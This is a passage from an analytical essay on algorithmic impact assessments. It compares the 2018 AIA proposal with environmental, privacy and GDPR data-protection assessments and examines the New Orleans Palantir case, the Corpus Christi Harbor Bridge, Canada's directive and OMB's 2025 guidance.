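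Local governments had meanwhile begun to regulate surveillance equipment. Seattle requires its agencies to disclose the surveillance tools they acquire and report how they propose to use them. By mid-March 2018, according to Reisman and colleagues, the city was publishing a list of its technologies but had not started the reports on those it already used. Santa Clara County in California went further in 2016 by requiring its elected supervisors to approve new surveillance technology. Selbst thought the county's impact reports were too slight to serve as a model, because they briefly explain a plan that already has momentum and the supervisors can only approve or reject it.

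Reisman and colleagues name human rights assessments as another source, citing the United Nations' 2011 principles on business and human rights. Under those principles, companies should identify the harm they may cause and consult the people affected. Reisman and colleagues likewise expect agencies to talk to affected communities before the AIA's formal comment period, but do not explain which features they took from human rights assessments.

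### The four schemes side by side

The table shows the rules as they stood in spring 2018. The GDPR was already law but did not apply until May, and the EIS column includes steps from CEQ rules that are no longer in force.

| | EIS | PIA | DPIA | AIA (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Federal agencies | Federal agencies | Companies and public bodies that control personal data | Public agencies |
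| Trigger | Major federal action with significant environmental effects | New IT system or collection involving identifiable information | Processing likely to pose a high risk to people's rights | Any system that meets the agency's published definition |
| Timing | Before the decision | Before developing or buying the system | Before processing starts | Before acquisition; also for systems in use |
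| Alternatives | Required, including no action | Required for major systems, under OMB guidance | Not required, but the controller must assess necessity and proportionality | Not required |
| Publication | Draft and final statement | Yes, if practicable | Voluntary | Yes |
| Public comment | On scope and on the draft, with written answers | None | Views of people affected, where appropriate | Yes; length and duty to answer left open |
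| Outside review | Comments from other expert agencies | OMB receives it with the budget request | Regulator, if a high risk remains | Researchers and auditors, mainly after deployment |
| Challenge | Court review of the process | No dedicated route; suits rarely succeed | Regulator can order changes, fine or ban | Oversight body or court; legal standard left open |
| Renewal | Supplement if important facts change before the action is complete | When changes create new privacy risks | When the risk changes | On a schedule, such as every two years |

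The AIA is, on paper, the most open of the four assessments. However, it has weaker requirements than the EIS for considering alternatives and is less specific about how an agency must handle comments.

### How accurate the report is about its models

To show that the EIS works, Reisman and colleagues quote the sentence in which Bamberger and Mulligan report that many people thought NEPA had succeeded. They leave out the surrounding points that agencies resisted at first and that agency employees themselves attributed the change to oversight by the courts and the White House.

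The omission affects the design of the AIA, which has a possible role for courts but no equivalent of CEQ and its common rules. Each agency writes its own definition, organises its own comment period and plans its own research access. Reisman and colleagues suggest an independent, government-wide body, but as an option, and mainly to fund and support research and community engagement. They warn that without oversight an AIA could become a box for agencies to tick, and give this as the reason for the challenge period.

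Reisman and colleagues say even less about PIAs, which they mention only in lists of precedents. This is odd, because PIAs were the closest American precedent for assessing government software, and the paper they cite for NEPA's success is mainly about PIAs.

The statement that DPIAs "are not shared with the public" is too strong. The GDPR lets organisations decide whether to publish them, and regulators encourage publication. But the Article 29 Working Party accepted that the published version might only state that a DPIA had taken place, so the practical contrast with the AIA is fair.

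Reisman and colleagues also write that an organisation must consult the regulator if it finds a system to be high risk. Article 36 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives them some support, since it requires consultation where processing would pose a high risk "in the absence of measures" to reduce it. The British blog Information Rights and Wrongs observed in *A Massive Impact for the ICO?* (2016) that this wording, read closely, covers risks the organisation has already dealt with. Almost every compulsory DPIA would then go to the regulator, because only high-risk processing requires a DPIA.

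Regulators rejected that reading before the AIA report appeared. The Article 29 Working Party gave the example of an organisation that stores personal data on laptops. If encryption, backups and access controls reduce the risk enough, the organisation can go ahead without consulting the regulator. Ireland's Data Protection Commission takes the same view in *Prior Consultation*. The 2018 report therefore makes the DPIA look like a tougher check than it is in practice.

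### A power to stop a system

Reisman and colleagues give some procedural grounds for challenge that a NEPA lawyer would recognise, such as an agency failing to disclose a system or letting a vendor block access with sweeping claims of trade secrecy. But they also want the public to be able to "prevent the system from being used when it fails to benefit affected communities". This goes well beyond NEPA, which lets an agency proceed even if it predicts serious harm. The proposal fits their rule that a self-assessment must explain why the system will have a net positive impact on the communities concerned.

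They do not say who would decide this or by what test. Software that directs patrols might please shopkeepers but burden the young men police stop more often. A judge would need to know which of them count as the affected community, how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and whether the agency must prove a benefit or the challenger must prove there is none. The oversight body and the court are also very different forums, and in most places a legislature would have to create any new right to sue.

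Selbst had already favoured some judicial review of the decision itself, with extra weight for preventing discrimination, because he regarded NEPA's purely procedural character as a weakness. But he saw a limit to such review, because courts have no agreed standard of fairness by which to judge a system. The more strictly they review the outcome, the more they take over a choice that he would otherwise leave to the police and public comment. He still concluded that such review would do more good than harm.

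Reisman and colleagues cite the Santa Clara ordinance as the precedent for stopping a system. Under that ordinance, elected supervisors vote, and they can refuse a purchase without a legal test for whether it benefits the community. The report thus uses a political veto as precedent for a power that it would partly give to courts.

### No required study of alternatives

None of the four disclosures includes a comparison with other options, and no later stage adds one. The closest element is the case for a net positive impact. Reisman and colleagues also expect agencies to become better at assessing "different types of systems", but they describe this as a benefit of doing AIAs, not a duty. CEQ's rules, OMB's guidance on major systems and Selbst's proposal, which Reisman and colleagues cite, all required consideration of alternatives.

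Without alternatives to compare, an agency can assess one vendor's product, find it acceptable on balance and never ask whether a simpler tool or more staff would have done better. Selbst saw the option of doing nothing as the main way for police to ask whether software would be better or worse than their existing discriminatory practices. That comparison could favour the software, so leaving it out can also weaken an agency's case for buying.

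There are arguments for leaving out alternatives. Selbst admits that the number of possible algorithms is practically infinite, since designers can always change the data or what the system predicts. He relies on the word "reasonable" to limit the task and expects people to sue over its meaning. A city department with a small budget might prefer a shorter assessment. But Reisman and colleagues do not make this argument or mention the omission. The public could propose alternatives in comments, but the agency would have no stated duty to study them.

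### Palantir's gift to New Orleans

Reisman and colleagues use New Orleans to show what an AIA might have prevented. In February 2018, Type Investigations and The Verge revealed that the city's police had used Palantir's software for six years to identify people likely to commit violence or become its victims (Type Investigations, 2018). Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed the agreement on 23 February 2012. The licence was free, so the deal never went through public procurement. Key council members did not know of it, and the council had no power to approve police contracts.

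Palantir's software linked people through police records, recorded jail phone calls, social media and the cards officers fill in after encounters, even when they make no arrest. Analysts used it to draw up a list of about 3,900 people at high risk of involvement in gun violence. In January 2013 the city also let Palantir use the city's account for a commercial database of public records. The two academics who had helped design the police department's gang database did not know that it supplied data to Palantir's system.

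No federal or European assessment law covered this arrangement, so the comparison has to imagine city rules built like each of the four.

A rule modelled on the EIS would have required the city to decide first whether the effects on residents were likely to be significant. If they were, the city would have had to publish a draft comparing Palantir's software with other ways of reducing violence, including existing methods, and answer comments on it before the mayor signed in February 2012. The rule would have covered a gift, because it depends on the action, not the price. The mayor could still have signed once the city had properly completed these steps.

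A PIA rule would have required the city to describe the data, its uses and its recipients before developing or buying the system. A reluctant official might have argued that accepting a free licence did not count as buying. The commercial records would have required an update in January 2013. The public would have had no comment period, and the police might have withheld the document as sensitive.

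A DPIA rule would have required an assessment before processing began, because the software evaluated individuals and combined criminal records with other data on a large scale. The city would have had to justify searching the records of people it had never arrested. A regulator could have intervened if the city had admitted that a high risk remained, but residents and council members might still have learned nothing.

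The AIA is the only one of the four schemes written with donated systems in mind. Reisman and colleagues say it should cover a system however the agency acquires it. Under the AIA, the police would have had to publish their definition of an automated decision system, the system's purpose, a self-assessment and a plan for researchers by February 2012, then take comments and allow challenges. If officers had started using the software at once, researchers could have examined it by about August. The assessment would have needed renewing in February 2014, 2016 and 2018.

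The renewals could have been especially useful, because they would have required the police to defend the software while claims like James Carville's were circulating. In January 2014 Carville, a political consultant and paid adviser to Palantir, said on the radio that murders had fallen by about a third since the project began. Nicholas Corsaro, one of the academics behind the gang database, later helped to evaluate the city's anti-violence programme, which used Palantir's lists. According to Type Investigations, he found no statistically significant decline in the targeted neighbourhoods that coincided with the programme's start.

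Reisman and colleagues believe that an AIA would have subjected the system to more rigorous review and might have led to its rejection. They have some support from what happened after the system was exposed. Two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office said that it would not renew the contract (Type Investigations, *New Orleans Ends Its Palantir Predictive Policing Program*, 2018). But it is hard to know how much the publicity mattered, because Mayor Landrieu was about to leave office and the last extension had been due to expire before the story was published. Landrieu was also promoting the wider programme in 2012, and the department under him would have written both the definition and the self-assessment.

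A writer for the ACLU, the civil liberties organisation, had heard a presentation about the software at a conference on big data, but argued that busy council members could not be expected to learn of it that way and that cities needed a regular process for putting such programmes before them. The ACLU's model ordinance would also have required the council to approve the rules for using the technology. In New Orleans, where the council had no say over police contracts, that vote would have been a more definite check than a challenge period with no named forum or legal standard.

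## How assessing an algorithm differs from assessing a highway or a database

An automated decision system has less obvious boundaries than a highway, which a department can draw on a map, or a database, whose fields an agency can list. An AIA therefore starts by defining what counts as an automated decision system.

### What to assess

Reisman and colleagues contrast the spell-checker, which an AIA should not cover, with the Educational Value-Added Assessment System, a statistical model that many American school authorities used to rate teachers. They suggest that an education department's definition should cover tools that evaluate "an individual teacher's performance or effectiveness in the classroom", which includes the model but not the spell-checker. An agency can easily write such wording for a system that people are already arguing about, but this is harder when it has to define its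 systems before it knows what vendors will offer.

The software is also only part of the system. A defendant's risk score depends on what police and court staff enter, and its effect depends on what the judge does with it. Two courts could run identical code and treat defendants quite differently, so neither can rely on a vendor's test of the code to predict how its own system will behave.

Some agencies could not have listed their systems. Reisman and colleagues describe a media law class at the University of Maryland that asked all fifty states for records about the algorithms they used to assess criminal risk. The answers varied so much that the states were hard to compare, and the students sometimes had to explain what a criminal justice algorithm was to the officials responsible for the records.

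The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate an individual, for example their health, reliability or movements. Software that forecasts burglaries street by street may fall outside that definition, although residents of a street it marks as high risk may see many more police. Reisman and colleagues would add wording to cover any tool that predicts crime trends and recommends where to send officers. As with a highway, the agency has to start from the places the software affects and find out who lives there.

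### Harms that are hard to see

Residents can usually tell that a new road has made their homes noisier. Someone whom software has rated a poor risk may not know that software was involved, and even a full explanation of that one decision would not reveal a pattern like the one in New York's police stops. Reisman and colleagues think researchers could often find such patterns by comparing a system's inputs with its outputs, without seeing the source code. For many systems, researchers would still need the training data or a record of past decisions. These can be sensitive, so sharing them with outside reviewers can create the kind of privacy risk that a PIA is meant to examine.

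Some harms do not show up in a record of decisions. Reisman and colleagues distinguish harms of allocation, where a group loses access to something valuable, from harms of representation, where a system reinforces a group's subordination. Refusing mortgages to everyone in a particular zip code is a harm of allocation. Google's photo software caused a harm of representation when it labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. An agency can look for harms of allocation by comparing refusal rates between groups, but it has no comparable measure for harms of representation.

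An accurate system can also be harmful. Face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person when it fails, but even when it works perfectly, it can discourage people from attending a protest. *Assembling Accountability* calls this the specification dilemma. A test of error rates would detect the false match but count the correct identification of a protester as a success.

An agency that buys software from a vendor may also have no right to see how it works. Reisman and colleagues accept that vendors have some genuine trade secrets but doubt that these include a system's existence, its purpose or the results of the agency's own assessment. They want contracts to require vendors to waive secrecy over information about testing, performance and unequal effects on different groups. The agency should raise this before it signs, when it can still choose another vendor, though a small town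 may have little bargaining power even then.

Finally, the system an agency assesses may differ from the one it uses two years later. The vendor may update the model, officials may use its scores for a new purpose, or the population it is applied to may change even if the code doesn't. A highway stays where the agency said it would be, even though its traffic changes. These possible changes to an algorithmic system and its use are the main reason for the AIA's scheduled renewals and continuing access for researchers.

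### How impacts differ from harms

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that an assessor cannot simply find an impact, because people have to agree on what to measure. They must also compare it with a world in which the project never happened, which nobody can observe. The resulting figure stands in for the harm and may be a poor substitute, a problem that better access would not solve. *Assembling Accountability*, by the same researchers, gives the example of hiring software. The measured impact might be a difference in error rates between men and women, while the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job.

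Standard measures also leave out people's circumstances. If a benefits system delays one payment in a hundred by a month, its error rate is the same whoever is affected, but the delay is harder on a claimant whose rent is due than on one with savings.

Metcalf and colleagues argue that measurement alone does not make anyone accountable, and that there must also be a forum, meaning a body that can judge the assessment and require changes. They point out that in a privacy impact assessment (PIA) the agency assesses its own effects on privacy and then declares the assessment adequate. They think environmental assessment does better, because the organisation that wants to build is separate from the regulator that judges the effects.

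*Assembling Accountability* found that none of the AIAs proposed or adopted by then adequately covered all ten of its components. On that list, the 2018 proposal looks weakest on the forum, the impacts and the method. It leaves open who decides a challenge and how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. It also lets each agency decide how to test for bias, so two police departments could assess the same product in ways that nobody can compare.

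Environmental assessors have had decades to agree on methods. American highway agencies, for instance, use federal noise limits for different kinds of property. But an established method can still hide a harm, as it did in the highway case that Reisman and colleagues cite as a warning.

### The Harbor Bridge in Corpus Christi

The documents contradict most of what Reisman and colleagues write about the Corpus Christi highway. In their account, the environmental assessment missed the further segregation that the road would cause, and residents won a settlement from the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA).

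The US 181 Harbor Bridge project replaced a 1959 bridge over Corpus Christi's ship channel and moved the highway it carried. The Texas Department of Transportation and the Federal Highway Administration jointly led the environmental study. They opened the draft environmental impact statement for comment for 75 days, received 76 comments, and compared four routes that met the project's purpose (*US 181 Harbor Bridge Final EIS Summary*, 2014).

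| Route | Construction cost | New land | Effect on the Northside neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | $558 million | 30.5 acres | Keeps the existing barrier to downtown, with four more underpasses |
| Red (chosen) | $637 million | 58.5 acres | Removes the barrier to downtown but divides Hillcrest from Washington-Coles |
| Orange | $630 million | 49.8 acres | Cuts through Washington-Coles |
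| West | $679 million | 69.8 acres | Runs between Hillcrest and the refineries; makes it harder for Hillcrest to reach the highways |

Hillcrest and Washington-Coles together make up the Northside. Until the 1940s, Washington-Coles was the only part of the city where Black people could legally live. Hillcrest opened to them when Washington-Coles became overcrowded. Residents who opposed the Red route most often preferred the Green one.

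The EIS did predict the harm. FHWA's *Letter of Finding* (2017) quotes the EIS's statement that "the degree of separation of the Hillcrest neighborhood would be magnified" by the Red route. The EIS also predicted that the main street joining the two neighbourhoods would close and that the Northside as a whole would become less cohesive. TxDOT recommended the route anyway, arguing that moving the highway would help redevelop downtown.

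In March 2015 two Hillcrest residents complained to FHWA under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids racial discrimination in programmes that receive federal money. That December FHWA and TxDOT, the two agencies that had led the EIS, settled the complaint in a *Voluntary Resolution Agreement*. The residents were not parties to it, and TxDOT disputed that it had violated Title VI. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which had assisted the residents' lawyers, valued the agreement at tens of millions of dollars. Most of what it listed was help with moving and improvements to the area, not damages.

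When the two agencies later disagreed about how to carry out the agreement, FHWA formally found that choosing the Red route violated Title VI. It accepted that the old bridge needed replacing but found that less discriminatory routes would have served the purpose. Its evidence came mainly from the EIS. FHWA thought that planned development and the rules protecting parks and historic sites had apparently counted for more than the history and cohesion of a Black community.

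The EIS did have blind spots, which support Metcalf and colleagues' argument about measurement. Noise would affect almost the same number of places on the Red and Green routes, 538 and 522. But it would rise by more than 10 decibels, which people hear as a doubling in loudness, at 33 places on the Red route and 11 on the Green. Apart from those along an interstate that the project would widen on either route, the places on the Green route were a park, a medical facility and a cemetery, while those on the Red route were public housing, other homes and a church. When the federal housing department asked about falling property values, TxDOT replied that they were too speculative to count under NEPA.

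The case differs from their account in other ways. They describe environmental assessments as measuring effects on resources such as water, air and soil, but this one described a divided community in terms its residents would have recognised. The case also differs in that the same agencies, TxDOT and FHWA, jointly proposed the bridge and led the study of it. The outside check came from FHWA's civil rights office, which was part of the same agency but applied a different law and could recommend withholding money.

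Public consultation added options but did not change the outcome. Comments at the scoping stage led the agencies to add the West route and a tunnel, and FHWA found no discrimination in how TxDOT had consulted people. TxDOT's staff told investigators that the Red route had been the likely choice since a feasibility study in 2003, though they said it was not yet a clear one.

The agreement let owners sell their homes and offered them and their tenants help with moving, but it did not reunite the neighbourhood. Owner-occupiers who stayed could instead accept at least $7,500 for a covenant that ended residential use of the property once they sold it or died. FHWA issued its 2017 finding because TxDOT was not offering landlords the same relocation benefits as owner-occupiers. This gave landlords less reason to sell, which made their tenants less likely to get help. Two weeks later, TxDOT (2017)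 wrote that the agencies had agreed on changes to the settlement.

The new bridge opened on 28 June 2025. By that February the port authority owned 440 residential properties in the area of the agreement, according to TxDOT's *Harbor Bridge Project Northside Neighborhoods Voluntary Resolution Agreement Quarterly Report* (2026). In 2015 the Lawyers' Committee estimated that Hillcrest had about 450 households. Properties and households are different units, but the figures suggest that little of the neighbourhood is still privately owned.

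Reisman and colleagues cite Corpus Christi to show why an AIA needs public notice and comment, which would help an agency find harms it had overlooked, but the case is better evidence for the AIA's challenge period. The agencies held a long comment period, identified the harm and went ahead. They had to offer more because a law prohibited some outcomes and an office could threaten the project's funding.

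### Testing and withdrawing software

The Texas agencies had to forecast the Harbor Bridge's effects, such as traffic noise in 2035, because they could not build four bridges and compare the damage. An agency choosing software can test several products on the same past cases, or let a new system make recommendations for a few months while staff decide without looking at them. It can repeat the tests after each update. If the results are bad, it can stop using the software, as New Orleans did within weeks of the news reports about Palantir, whereas the Harbor Bridge will not be moved.

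An AIA has an advantage over an EIS because it depends less on getting the forecast right the first time. Reisman and colleagues were right to put so much of the outside review after the system goes into use.

The advantage has limits. Past cases reflect past decisions. Arrest records, for example, depend on where police looked for crime as well as where it happened, so software can score well on them by repeating the same pattern. Switching a system off does not release someone who is in jail because of it or return a child to a family. An agency may also have cut the staff who used to do the work by hand. And if officials believe they can always turn the software off later, they have less reason to think hard before buying it.

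### What agencies do when they assess their own systems

Selbst's 2018 proposal for the police relied on the threat of lawsuits, but he was less confident about enforcement in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), which mainly concerned private companies. Since only the company knows its system well, a regulator has to leave it a good deal of discretion, which staff will use in ways that avoid liability and protect profits. Selbst therefore expected AIAs to do little at first to make companies deal with harms early. He was more hopeful that the documents they produced could teach regulators what to require later, even if companies complied only in part, and he thought the habit of writing them might gradually change the industry's culture.

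His argument applies to public agencies too, because they often buy systems from such companies and have their own reasons to avoid embarrassment. Homeland Security and the State Department produced very different PIAs under the same law, so AIAs will probably vary just as much.

Canada has the best-known government scheme. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, requires federal departments to complete an AIA before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. The AIA is an online questionnaire, which in recent versions has had 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. Each answer earns points, and a department that scores at least 80 per cent of the available points for reducing risk can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The resulting score places the system in one of four impact levels. From the second level up, the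 department must get an expert to review the system, and at the top two levels a person must make the final decision.

The questionnaire solves one problem with the 2018 proposal because every department answers the same questions, so readers can compare the results. It also illustrates Metcalf and colleagues' objection, because whoever set the points decided in advance how much each harm matters.

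The Canadian version kept only parts of the public's role. Departments must publish their results, but they don't have to publish a draft or take comments on it. The department chooses the outside reviewer, who may work for another government body, and researchers have no general right of access. Departments must tell people how to contest a decision about themselves, but the directive includes no procedure for contesting the assessment. By spring 2024 departments had published about 20 assessments, while a register compiled by Joanna Redden of Western University listed nearly 300 automated tools in federal use. The published assessments therefore cover only a small part of what the government uses, though this doesn't prove that departments broke the rules, because many of the tools may not make or support administrative decisions.

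In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), Nari Johnson and Hoda Heidari tested whether filling in such forms changes how people think. They assigned roles, such as product manager or machine-learning scientist, to 38 students on a university course about AI and society. Each team completed one of three existing assessments for one of two imaginary generative AI systems, and the students answered questionnaires before and after. Johnson and Heidari found preliminary evidence that the exercise changed the students' views of the risks and of how much responsibility AI experts have for dealing with them. The students also criticised the forms' format and content, and doubted that the forms would do much to foresee or prevent harm.

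The students had chosen a course on the ethics of AI and had no product to launch, so they were probably more willing than most officials to look for problems. The study also measured opinions, not decisions. It covered only the self-assessment, because a classroom exercise has no public comments, outside auditors or legal challenges.

In April 2025, OMB told US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and complete an impact assessment before using it. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it. Agencies should seek public feedback where appropriate, but OMB set no comment period for the assessments and gave outside researchers no right of access. It also told agencies to offer people a way to appeal decisions that AI affects. Someone who loses a benefit can therefore dispute the loss, but has no set procedure for arguing that the agency should not use the software.
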